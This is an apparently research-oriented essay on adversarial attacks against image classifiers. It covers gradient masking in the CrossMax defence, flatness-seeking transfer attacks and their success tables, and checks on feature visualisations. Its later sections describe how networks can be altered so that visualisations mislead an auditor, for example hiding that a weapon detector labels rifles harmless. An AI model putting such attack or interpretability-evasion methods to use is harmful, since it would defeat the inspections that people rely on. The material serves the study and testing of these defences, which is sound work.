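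Zhang and colleagues also ran a unit test for attacks. They replaced the model's last layer with one that guarantees an adversarial example near every input, and then ran the original attack on the altered model. A sound attack should find nearly all of these examples, but this one found only 60%. This shows that the original evaluation could miss adversarial examples that were certain to exist. The 60% figure can't be used to correct the original results, because the altered model may be easier or harder to attack than the real one.

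### Why CrossMax misleads the gradient

The slices point to randomness as the main problem, but CrossMax caused trouble even without it. The rule starts from a table of logits with one row per layer and one column per class:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from its row, so that every layer's favourite class scores 0.
2. Subtract the highest value in each column from that column.
3. For each class, output the third-highest value in its column.

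Steps 2 and 3 together give a class its third-highest value minus its highest. Suppose that after step 1 the attacker's target class scores −3, −4, −5 and −9 in four layers. CrossMax gives it −5 − (−3) = −2. Following the gradient of this number raises the third layer's score and lowers the first layer's, although the first layer is the closest to being fooled. A plain average gives −5.25, and following its gradient raises all four scores.

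CrossMax rewards agreement between layers by design. As a result, each step of a gradient attack can undo some of the previous step's progress. A slice of loss values doesn't show this clearly because the problem is the gradient's direction.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by optimising images against a version of the model with a plain average and then testing them on the real model. This is a good general test for gradient masking. A direct attack has access to the real model, so it should do at least as well as an attack made for a substitute. If the substitute's images work better, the direct attack has failed to find images at least as effective as those.

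KellerJordan's *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble* applied the same idea to a CrossMax ensemble of separate models. Adversarial images made against the corresponding ordinary ensemble lowered its robust accuracy from about 77% to about 2%.

### Reading the attack table

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and tested it on 100 images, so each image counts for one percentage point. They ran every test ten times because of the randomness. On CIFAR-10, the corrected results are:

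| Attack | Robust accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | |
| 500 plain gradient steps | 54.0% | −7.8 |
| Images made for the plain-average version | 32.6% | −21.4 |
| Adding expectation over transformation | 27.5% | −5.1 |
| Adding a final bundle of changes, including more averaging | 11.3% | −16.2 |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to about 14%.

Averaging over the randomness may account for more than the 5 points the table attributes to it. Zhang and colleagues think the 500 plain steps beat AutoAttack because so many steps cope better with the randomness, which is another form of averaging. The final bundle also contains more averaging. Averaging would account for 29 of the 50.5 points if the 500-step run and the whole bundle worked that way, and 5 if neither did. Adding the changes in a different order could also give different shares.

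The effect of replacing CrossMax is easier to isolate, because it accounts for the largest single drop and nothing else changed in that row. The defence therefore masked its gradients in at least two ways, one random and one deterministic, and averaging over random draws could fix only the first.

### The error and Fort's reply

The accuracies reported for the first version of the attack were much lower, at 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) attributes them to an error in the limit on changes to the image. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round kept the image within 8/255 of the previous round's result instead of the original photograph.

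When Fort reran the code, the largest change to a pixel value was 8/255 after one round, then 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255 after the next three. After twenty rounds it could reach 160/255. Fort found the error in December 2024 while trying to reproduce the attack. Zhang confirmed it by email, and Florian Tramèr, the senior member of the team, publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake". The figures of 11.3% and roughly 14% above come from the corrected version. Comparing the finished images with the original photographs would have revealed the error, since no pixel value should differ by more than 8/255.

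Fort also argued that the defence keeps meaningful robustness. In a test with the correct budget, a stronger model that combined all 54 layers had a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. The note doesn't give the attack's settings, and accuracy under one attack is an upper limit on robustness because a better attack can lower it. An accuracy of 20% is less than half of the original claim and well below the 43% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan listed for the best competing model, which used adversarial training.

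Fort also questions what should count as a successful attack. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. Most people saw a road in what was originally a picture of a house, and a mountain in what was originally a picture of the sea. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see in a tiny photograph, the model isn't clearly wrong to change its answer. That's a reasonable objection to the benchmark, but two selected images aren't enough to show how often it applies. We would need people to label all the successful attacks, mixed with untouched photographs, without a shortlist.

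The correction doesn't change the main finding that the defence appeared robust mostly because the attacks were weak. Its recognisable pictures did not rule this out. A search that can change pixels by 128/255 over 400 steps can follow broad trends in the loss, while an attack limited to 8/255 may never get past local obstacles. Recognisable pictures are therefore evidence that a long search works, but only weak evidence that a short-range attack has found the adversarial examples within its limit.

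*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, finds no single test for gradient masking that covers deterministic models, randomised models, models with several types of input, and AI agents. It also describes defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, where the usual code computes the wrong gradient through the cleaning stage. Averaging over more random draws would not correct this, because the gradient from every draw has the same error.

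### Which remedies smooth which surface

Of the four remedies, only pixel noise is guaranteed to make the expected loss surface smoother. For any single draw of noise, the surface is the original one displaced sideways, and it is just as rugged. The search also jumps between these displaced copies from step to step, as in Zhang and colleagues' first plot.

Averaging over extra models or jitter gives a weaker guarantee. The Hessian of an average is the average of the Hessians, so its largest eigenvalue in absolute value can't exceed the average of the individual largest ones. Suppose ten models each have a curvature of 100 along one direction and none along the others. The average has a largest curvature of 10 if the ten directions are at right angles to each other, but 100 if they are all the same. Averaging can also give a larger curvature than the smoothest model has alone. For example,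 averaging two models with curvatures of 1 and 100 in the same direction gives 50.5.

A shift only rearranges the pixels, so each shifted version of the loss is as rugged as the original. Jitter smooths the expected loss surface to the extent that the rough directions, after shifting back, differ from one shift to another. On a perfectly shift-invariant network they would be the same, so jitter would not smooth the surface. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues measured the effect of jitter alone on curvature, so how much it smooths the loss surface of a real network remains open.

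Building the image from several resolutions, using momentum and blurring the gradient all leave the loss unchanged as a function of the pixels. However, using several resolutions can make the loss more sharply curved as a function of the components at each resolution, so large steps in the coarsest components tend to overshoot.

| Remedy | Expected surface | Gradient at one image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Smoother, with a guaranteed limit | Varies between draws |
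| Jitter | Smoother only if the rough directions differ between shifts | Varies between draws |
| Several models, all used at each step | Smoother than the models' average only if their rough directions differ | Exact |
| Several models, one drawn at each step | The same | Varies between draws |
| Several resolutions | Unchanged | Exact |
| Momentum or a blurred gradient | Unchanged | Exact, but the step no longer follows it |

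## Whether flat maxima transfer better

A remedy can also help by changing where the search ends. For example, pixel noise may lead the search to flatter maxima. Several newer attacks look for flat maxima directly, on the theory that these maxima transfer better.

### The displaced surface

The theory assumes that the target model's loss surface is roughly the surrogate's, shifted slightly sideways. An image at the top of a peak on the surrogate's surface is then partway down the same peak on the target's. Zheng and colleagues give this as the intuition behind their attack.

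For example, take two peaks in one dimension, where x is the distance from the top:

- narrow peak: 10 exp(−2x²)
- broad peak: 7 exp(−x²/18)

If the target's surface is the same but displaced, the image scores as follows:

| Displacement | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

A search on the surrogate alone selects the narrow peak because it is higher. The broad peak scores higher on the target once the displacement exceeds about 0.43. If an image needs a score of 5 to fool the target, the narrow peak works up to a displacement of 0.59 and the broad one up to 2.5. How much flatness helps therefore depends on how far the target's surface is displaced from the surrogate's.

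The argument also depends on the target having the same peaks. A surrogate may have a broad peak for a pattern that no other model responds to, and an image on that peak won't transfer.

Real models may differ by more than a simple displacement. If displacement were the only difference, the target's gradient at an image would equal the surrogate's gradient a short distance away. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of different classifiers. Either the surrogate's gradient turns by nearly a right angle over that short distance, or the surfaces differ in other ways too. The displacement argument might still hold for the broad shape that Wu and colleagues expect accurate networks to share.

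### Three ways to look for flatness

For a small displacement d, the score changes to about

s(x + d) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x)·d + ½ dᵀHd

where H is the Hessian. An image therefore transfers well under the theory if its score is high, its slope is small and the score doesn't curve down sharply. The slope matters because a perturbation budget usually stops the search before the slope reaches zero.

Reverse adversarial perturbation, or RAP (2022), deals with all of these at once by maximising the worst score nearby:

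maximise over x: the minimum of s(x + ε) over all ε with no value larger than ρ

At each iteration, RAP first takes several small steps that lower the score and computes the gradient at the point it reaches. It then applies that gradient to the image from before those steps. With ρ = 1 in the example, the narrow peak has a value of 1.4 and the broad one 6.6, so the ranking reverses. This inner search can slow progress at the beginning, so RAP omits it from the early iterations.

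PGN (2023) penalises the length of the gradient, which limits the slope term. Maximising s − λ‖∇s‖ seems to require the Hessian, since the gradient of the penalty is λHu, where u is the direction of ∇s. But a finite difference between two gradients, a distance h apart, gives nearly the same result:

step direction ≈ (1 − δ)∇s(x) + δ∇s(x − hu), with δ = λ/h

The search mixes the gradient at the image with the gradient slightly downhill from it. PGN samples random points around the image and averages over them, because penalising the slope at the image alone would not rule out a narrow peak, where the slope is also zero at the top.

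The Common Weakness attack (2024) is for several surrogates. Near model k's own best image p_k, the score that x loses on that model is at most about

½ ‖H_k‖ ‖x − p_k‖²

The attack is designed to favour flat peaks and to draw the models' best images together. If it transfers well, the closeness of those images may matter as much as the flatness of the peaks.

### How much they gain

Zheng and colleagues tested all three methods with five surrogates and 31 target models. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested RAP and PGN with a ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. The last column below is an average over their eight other models, calculated from their results.

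| Attack | 31 models, untargeted, budget 4/255 | 31 models, targeted, budget 16/255 | 8 models, untargeted, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22.2% | 1.8% | – |
| Momentum | 30.1% | 1.9% | 28.6% |
| RAP | 25.4% | 5.4% | 46.1% |
| PGN | 34.5% | 15.1% | 73.8% |
| Common Weakness | 34.5% | 19.5% | – |

Both teams were comparing the older attacks with their own methods, so the figures may understate the older attacks' performance. But Zheng's team includes researchers who developed RAP, which makes RAP's poor result in the first column more credible. RAP did worse than ordinary momentum there but much better in the single-surrogate test. The tests differ in the number of surrogates, the budget and the target models, any of which could explain the reversal.

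PGN's gain over momentum in the first column came entirely from ordinary target models. On models with adversarial training, the two were within 0.1 points. The Common Weakness attack gained 5 to 6 points on those models, but so did AdaEA, which only changes how the surrogates are combined and has no flatness term. Common Weakness may therefore have gained from combining the surrogates better.

Other methods without a flatness term also did well. SIA, which applies different random changes to different regions of the image, had a success rate of 45.1% in the first test. Adding RAP lowered this to 41.5%, while adding momentum raised it to 47.7%. Random resizing and padding had a success rate of 30.0% alone, 31.6% with RAP, 34.4% with PGN, 40.8% with Common Weakness and 43.5% with momentum. If flatness were the main thing these attacks lacked, RAP, PGN and Common Weakness, which seek it, should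 have helped more than momentum.

### Flatness over a varied set of models

Zheng and colleagues argue that earlier methods looked for flatness on too few models. Their attack, DRAP, fine-tunes five networks of different kinds for 40 rounds and saves a copy of each after every round, giving 200 surrogates. It then takes the surrogates one at a time and finds the worst nearby point for each. RAP would instead find one worst point for the average of all the models, which can be a weak test of each model.

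DRAP reached 46.2% in the untargeted test and 43.5% in the targeted one. The other attacks had only the five original networks, so most of this advantage could come from the additional models. An ablation supports that explanation:

| Target models | Without the flatness term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional networks | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary transformers and similar models | 36.3% | 42.6% |
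| Convolutional networks with adversarial training | 24.1% | 24.9% |
| Transformers with adversarial training | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| All 31 models | 43.6% | 46.1% |

The flatness term adds 2.5 points overall but hardly anything on the adversarially trained models. It also raises the full attack from 200 gradients to 1,075, because every update after the first 25 includes a search for a worst point, which takes five extra gradients. A fair comparison would give the version without the flatness term another 875 gradients, perhaps for more models or noisy copies of the image.

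When DRAP used RAP's shared worst point on its varied surrogates, it reached 43.9%, about the same as with no flatness term. The Common Weakness method reached 44.9%. How a method measures flatness therefore seems to matter, which doesn't follow from the simple picture of two peaks.

### What the theory guarantees

Zheng and colleagues also prove a limit on the attacker's loss against unseen models, where a low loss means a successful attack. Leaving out a small constant, it has the form

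loss on targets ≤ loss on surrogates + sharpness + difference between models + sampling error

Sharpness is how much the loss can rise within a small distance of the image. The third term compares the surrogates with the targets only on images that already fool the surrogates. By this account, flatness is not enough for transfer, because a flat image can still fail to fool the targets if they differ too much from the surrogates.

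The inequality also does not show that flatness is necessary. It limits how bad the result can be, and a sharp image may do much better than that limit. If the target were identical to a single surrogate, sharpness would do no harm, but the formula would still include a term for it.

The sampling error also makes the limit too loose to use here. For d pixel values and K surrogates, its main part is

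√[ (d/2) log(1 + γ²/ρ²) / 2(K − 1) ]

where γ is the budget and ρ the size of the neighbourhood. The test images have 268,203 pixel values. With 200 surrogates and a neighbourhood as large as the budget, this comes to about 15, and a smaller neighbourhood makes it larger. For a loss between 0 and 1, a limit of 15 rules nothing out. Bringing it below 1 would take more than 46,000 surrogates, and they would have to be independent draws, whereas DRAP's surrogates are successive versions of five networks.

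### Flat but too low

The two-peak example also shows how seeking flatness can go wrong. A very broad peak with a height of 4 would lose little height under almost any displacement, but it would never reach the required score of 5. Niu and colleagues think PGN has this problem. In their plots, PGN gave a flatter but lower surface than simple averaging over random points.

That simple averaging is the pixel noise remedy with momentum added. At each step, it averages the gradients at 20 copies of the image, each with uniform noise of up to 32/255 added. It reached 64% on the eight other models, compared with 29% for momentum alone and 74% for PGN. So noise alone can produce most of PGN's gain, although the two methods' settings may not match exactly.

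Their own method, gradient-guided sampling, keeps the random size of each pixel's noise but takes its sign from the previous copy's gradient:

next copy = x + |noise| · sign(previous gradient)

Most of the copies therefore lie uphill from the image. Placing them there raised success from 64% to 80% with the same 20 gradients per step, so the gain did not come from extra computation. When the sign was taken from the running total of earlier gradients instead, success fell to 59%, apparently because the copies then all lay in much the same direction from the image.

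Gradient-guided sampling transferred better than RAP or PGN, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of flatness. RAP and PGN search nearby points where the attack scores lower and might fail, while gradient-guided sampling searches points where it scores higher. Its images had flatter surroundings than those from random sampling, but also a higher score, so the improvement could come from the flatness, the higher score or both.

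Targeted attacks show the cost in height more clearly. The averages for other models are again calculated from the reported results.

| Attack | Target label on ResNet-50 itself | Target label on eight other models | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 98.1% | Under 0.1% | 43.5 |
| RAP | 26.4% | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| PGN | 49.5% | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| Gradient-guided sampling | 90.7% | 8.5% | 4.9 |

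RAP and PGN often failed to produce the target label even on the surrogate. An image that doesn't reach the target class on one model is unlikely to reach it on another, however flat the loss is around it. Momentum almost always succeeded on the surrogate but almost never on other models.

The comparison is unequal because the methods took very different amounts of time per image. RAP ran for 400 steps and took about 20 times as long as gradient-guided sampling, though its smaller batches may account for part of that. PGN took about twice as long as gradient-guided sampling, as expected if each sample needs two gradients. Momentum was about nine times faster than gradient-guided sampling, so it could have been run with more models or altered copies in the same time.

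### Smooth surrogates can transfer badly

Evidence about the surrogate itself points to a second factor. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, started from the puzzle that a little adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate, while a lot makes it a worse one. (This is a different team from the one that attacked the CrossMax defence.)

They measured smoothness by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, averaged over ordinary images. This average describes the model as a whole, not the point where an attack ends, though they expect a smoother model to have fewer and wider peaks. They also measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and the target models' gradients.

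As they strengthened the adversarial training, the surrogate's smoothness rose quickly and then levelled off, while its gradients grew steadily less similar to the targets'. That would explain why transfer first rises and then falls. They suggest that the similarity drops because adversarial examples are unlike natural photographs, so heavy adversarial training amounts to training on different data.

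Training the surrogate in other ways helps separate the two factors. The table shows average success on four target models with a budget of 8/255, calculated from their results. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81% | 27% |
| Label smoothing | 50% | 11% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 58% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 95% | 68% |
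| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 97% | 52% |
| SAM with a penalty on the input Jacobian | 98% | 77% |

Making the surrogate smoother is not enough to improve transfer. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident in the correct class, made the surrogate smoother on both datasets but reduced transfer by more than a third on CIFAR-10 and by more than half on ImageNette. It also made the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of the targets.

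SAM also favours flat minima, but in the network's weights instead of the image. Surrogates trained with SAM were less smooth than those trained with input penalties, but their adversarial examples transferred better on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SAM making the surrogate's gradients more similar to other models' gradients. Input penalties did better on ImageNette, so neither smoothness nor gradient similarity is always the more important factor. Combining SAM with input penalties worked best on both datasets.

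A smoothness measure based on curvature depends on the scale of the loss, which could affect the label smoothing result. Halving a loss halves its curvature but doesn't change the direction of any gradient, so an attack that uses only gradient directions would produce exactly the same images. Less confident networks may look smoother partly for this reason. Measures of flatness have the same problem unless they compare the drop in score with the score at the maximum.

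They support their account with a lower limit on the chance of transfer, but it is no more usable than the upper limit on loss. If the attack always fools the surrogate, the formula subtracts roughly √(2 − 2S) from 1, where S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients on any image. When S is below 0.5, this term is more than 1, so the guaranteed chance is below zero. The cosines that Liu, Chen and colleagues measured are far below 0.5.

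### Cause or by-product

Transferable images could lie at flat maxima without the flatness causing the transfer. Averaging over noise or over models favours patterns that survive small changes, and other models may recognise those same patterns. If so, finding that an attack produces both flatter maxima and better transfer would tell us little about whether one causes the other.

One way to separate the effect of flatness from that of the score is to make many adversarial images from the same photograph and surrogate, and compare those with equal scores. If the flatter images still transfer better, the score can't be the reason. The flatter images might also be coarser or look more like the target class, so the comparison should match images on those properties too.

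A short search on the target model, starting from a finished image, would also measure the displacement by finding the direction and distance of the nearest peak. If the theory is right, flatness in that direction should predict transfer better than flatness in the random directions that Niu and colleagues plotted. The best neighbourhood size for RAP should also grow with the distance between the two models' peaks.

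A third test would plant a broad peak in the surrogate. Its training data could include ordinary photographs with a large, faint blue patch, all labelled "ostrich". An attack could then find a flat maximum by adding the patch, but a model trained without those photographs should have no such peak. If RAP or PGN added the patch more often than a plain search did, seeking flatness would make transfer worse.

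## Judging a finished visualisation

An adversarial example succeeds if it fools its target, but a feature visualisation has no single test of success. An image can pass any one of the checks below and fail the others.

| Question | Check | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image activate the target without the random transformations? | Run the finished image through the model unaltered | Real photographs, and images made the same way for other targets |
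| Does it do so on models left out of the search? | Test it on several models of different kinds | Images made for other targets |
| Does it help a person predict the model's behaviour? | Ask people which of two photographs activates the unit more | No picture, a picture made for another unit, and real photographs |
| Does it show how the model treats natural images? | Compare the activations in each layer with those for photographs | Photographs of the same class and of other classes |

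Each check needs several random starts, chosen before anyone looks at the results, because otherwise one good picture out of ten can be mistaken for a typical one.

### Activation without the random transformations

The search maximises an average over shifts, noise and perhaps several models, so the unmodified image may not activate the unit even if the final score is high. In a MACO search, for example, the model receives random crops and may never receive the whole image during the search.

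It helps to score the finished image twice, once unaltered and once as an average over 1,000 fresh random draws. If only the unaltered score is high, the activation depends on exact pixel values. If only the average is high, the unit probably responds to the picture only at a certain size or position, and readers should see it at that size or position.

The score also needs a baseline. Suppose the image gives an activation of 12, and the best of 50,000 photographs gives 9. If images made with the same recipe for 20 other units activate this unit at between 1 and 3, the picture is specific to its target. If they reach 10 to 13, the recipe produces images that activate almost any unit. Another useful comparison is an image optimised for a random direction in the layer's activations. If it looks equally convincing, a convincing picture is weak evidence that the unit has a meaning of its own.

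Removing one trick at a time, while keeping the starting images the same, shows what each adds to the others. Each picture should be shown with its activation, measured on the unaltered picture. If removing the pixel noise raises the activation from 12 to 20 and people recognise the picture just as often, the noise was lowering the activation for no benefit.

### Models left out of the search

A picture of a class passes this check if other models also classify it as that class. MACO's results varied widely between two sets of tests, so the image size and settings are worth reporting with the score. A person may still recognise nothing in a picture that passes, because an adversarial example that transfers between models would pass too.

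A picture that fails on other models is harder to interpret, because it may accurately show a quirk that only the original model has, as in the earlier watermark example. We can check by pasting the suspicious pattern into ordinary photographs. If it raises the score on the original model but not on the others, the picture shows a real quirk of that model. If it has no effect on the original model either, the pattern probably works only inside the optimised image.

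### Whether the picture helps people predict

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested images made by the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that strongly activated a channel of the classifier Inception V1. The other activated it very weakly. For reference, they had either images optimised for that channel or other photographs that activated it strongly. The main version provided nine such images, plus nine for the opposite extreme.

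| Experiment | Optimised images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, nine images for each extreme | 82% | 92% |
| 23 people, nine images for each extreme | 72% | 91% |
| The same 23 people, one strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |

Without reference images, people in the first experiment were correct about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. Optimised images raised this to 82%, and photographs to 92%. If people guess whenever they don't know, they knew the answer in 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

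The score for optimised images differed by 10 points between two groups doing much the same task, so the ranking of the two methods is more reliable than either percentage. Experts did no better than other people. Channels chosen for being easy to interpret gave slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That's a good answer for studying ordinary behaviour, but it leaves open whether optimised images would help more on unusual inputs. The test also used photographs from the two extremes of activation. Telling a moderately activating photograph from a slightly weaker one is probably much harder with either kind of reference.

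*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested the claim that optimised images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Participants had to predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with optimised images and 60% without any visualisation. The 60% baseline is needed because people can often guess which part of a photograph is important without help. The optimised images had no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives.

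Using a larger or newer model doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports similar experiments on nine models and found no benefit from a larger model or training set. The latest models appeared less interpretable than older ones. Results on Inception V1, a network from 2014, may therefore make the method look better than it would on newer models.

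Newer visualisation methods have mostly been tested in other ways. The 2025 study of VITAL and the 2026 study of Gemma both tested recognition. A person might recognise Jupiter in a picture without being able to predict which of two photographs activates the layer more. The MACO study came closer to testing prediction, but only for class outputs.

VITAL builds its pictures from real reference images, so Borowski and colleagues' task could test whether the pictures help people more than the references do. If they don't, the references alone would be the better explanation. The test would also need enough trials. With 200 independent answers per condition, the gap between 82% and 92% is about three standard errors, but with 50 it is only about one and a half.

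Smoothness may also be related to how easily people can interpret a unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) took 84 units that already had human interpretability scores and started a search for each one from photographs that activated it strongly. Units whose gradient changed direction less between the first steps tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. The correlation weakened when they included later steps, and they found no relationship between the scores and the search path's distance from a straight line. They call the evidence preliminary.

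### Whether the network treats the picture like a photograph

If a picture explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception V1 with ten classes and ten visualisations per class. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images, then rescaled it:

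similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis compares visualisations with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs within a class, and r_diff compares photographs from different classes. If these are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, the similarity is 0.2. A similarity of 1 means the network processes the visualisation like another photograph of the class, and 0 means the visualisation is no closer to photographs of the class than a photograph from a different class is.

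The similarity was near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes visualisations along different paths from photographs, so the visualisations don't explain how it handles natural images.

They also checked whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly, using photographs from a dataset with none of the network's classes. In all but the last few layers, these photographs resembled others of their own class much more than the visualisations resembled photographs of theirs. This kind of unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result.

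Position may explain some of the low correlation. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 filters at 112 by 112 positions, and the correlation compares them position by position. Photographs of a class often share a layout, with the animal in the middle and sky at the top. A visualisation may scatter eyes and fur across the frame, and would then score low even if it activated the right filters. Averaging each filter over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the low score is due to position and how much to the wrong filters being active.

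That version would need care with VITAL, which already optimises something close to the test score. A fairer test would use layers and photographs that the search did not use.

Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a visualisation shows what the unit responds to. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass even though the cow doesn't affect the unit's response.

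A function's maximum also doesn't determine its other values, even when the minimum is known too. Suppose two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 both have a minimum of 0 at the left end and a maximum of 1 at the right. One stays at 0 until the midpoint and then climbs, while the other climbs to 1 by the midpoint and stays there. Someone who knows only the two extremes can't tell whether the value at the midpoint is 0 or 1.

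Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. For any rule a viewer uses to predict a unit's activation from its extremes, there is another neural network unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't conflict with people scoring 82%. Their success depends on how trained networks usually behave, which the picture alone can't guarantee.

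### Networks altered to mislead

Deliberately altered networks provide a test of the checks themselves, because we know that the picture is wrong.

The simplest alteration by Geirhos and colleagues is a circuit of six units. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. Unit E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualisation search. The other three compute

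B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During a search, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut.

Adding such circuits to every output of Inception V1 lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The classifier E correctly distinguished photographs from search images 99.5% of the time, including images from early in the search. E was just as accurate when the search ran without jitter, rescaling and rotation, so removing those tricks would not expose the circuit.

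Their other method needs no classifier. It adds units that stay inactive for photographs and switch on only at the much higher activations that a search usually reaches. With this change, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly the same picture, but the network's accuracy didn't change. An activation far above that of any photograph is therefore a warning sign. Stopping the search at the highest activation found in photographs would defeat this method, although someone who knew about the limit could design another.

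Both methods add parts that an inspector could notice. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, kept the architecture and retrained the weights instead. They chose an image to plant, then trained the model towards two goals:

- for photographs, keep the activations close to the original ones
- in the region between the usual random starts and the planted image, make the unit's gradient point at the planted image.

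If q holds the search variables, such as Fourier coefficients, and q* is the planted image in the same form, the second goal's gradient is γ(q* − q). Each step of size ε then multiplies the remaining distance to q* by 1 − εγ. With εγ = 0.05, less than 1% of the distance is left after 100 steps.

In the ideal case, the search objective is perfectly smooth and has a single maximum, but the picture at that maximum is fabricated. Smooth optimisation that ends in a stable picture is therefore not evidence that the picture is faithful.

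The proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but Bareeva and colleagues also ran trials with random transformations. These included rotation by up to 20 degrees, rescaling and cropping. For the two transformers, ViT-L/32 and CLIP, they also added pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Similarity below is the cosine between the CLIP vectors for the visualisation and the planted image.

| Model | Real feature → planted image | Similarity, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
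|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gondola → combine harvester | 0.64 → 0.75 | 71.9% → 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Wolf spider → Dalmatian | 0.53 → 0.69 | 76.1% → 75.1% |
| ViT-L/32 | Broccoli → sea lions | 0.51 → 0.50 | 77.0% → 76.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Assault rifle → gentoo penguin | 0.60 → 0.88 | 99.3% → 98.0% (other weapons) |

The transformations didn't prevent the manipulation. The ResNet-50 picture showed the Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of its tennis ball, though not the original layout. On ViT-L/32, similarity to the planted image didn't rise, but the pictures matched a caption about sea lions better than one about broccoli. MACO's pictures for the same altered network also matched the sea lion caption better, so fixing the Fourier magnitudes didn't prevent the manipulation either.

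Small networks, attacked without random transformations, reproduced the planted image almost exactly. The copies in larger networks were less precise. The transformations may be the reason, but those networks also take larger images, and Bareeva and colleagues think larger images are harder to store exactly.

Using several random starts didn't expose the manipulation either. Across 100 searches on ResNet-50, the similarity varied by only about 0.02. Agreement between starts shows that the search is stable, but a search that finds a planted peak can also be very stable. Starting from a photograph might help, since this attack is designed for the usual random starts, but Geirhos and colleagues found that their silent units still worked when the search started from one.

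In the CLIP example, someone had trained a weapon detector to label assault rifles as harmless. The relevant feature still separated photographs of rifles from other photographs perfectly, but its visualisation showed a penguin. An auditor who relied on the visualisation would have missed the problem.

Checking real photographs did expose the attack. The 100 photographs that most activated the rifle feature included no penguins, and about 91 were the same as before the attack. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, but the Dalmatian had moved into first place. An auditor should therefore look well beyond the top few photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also point to work on manipulating which photographs rank highest, so this check has limits too.

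### Legibility and what came from the model

Nobody needs to tamper with a network for its visualisations to mislead. A prior, meaning any preference for natural-looking images that the search adds to the model's own score, can supply part of the picture. In the simplest form, the search maximises

s(x) + λ log p(x)

where s is the unit's activation, p(x) measures how natural the image is and λ sets the strength of the prior. Suppose a recognisable picture has an activation of 20 and a log p of −10, while a noisy one has 30 and −40. The search prefers the noisy picture when λ is below 1/3 and the recognisable one when it is above. A stronger prior makes the image easier to read, but it also means that more of the image may be there because it looks natural rather than because the unit responds to it.

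Legibility alone says little about the model in any case, as the recognisable pictures from the multi-resolution defence showed.

Weakening the prior doesn't solve the problem, because the search then shows patterns that never occur in real inputs. Geirhos and colleagues could tell visualisations from photographs 99.5% of the time, even though the recipe that made them already used shifts and preconditioning. A noisy picture may correctly show what activates a unit most, yet show almost nothing about what activates it in a photograph. Those patterns are what someone studying adversarial examples wants to see, but they distract someone studying how a model recognises birds.

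The random-target control can show how much the prior contributes. The experimenter makes pictures for ten units with the same recipe, then shows people the top photographs for one unit and asks which picture belongs to it. All ten pictures share the prior, so it can't help anyone choose. If people are right no more than 10% of the time, the pictures give them little usable information about the units, however natural they look. Repeating the test at several values of λ would show where extra legibility stops helping people choose.

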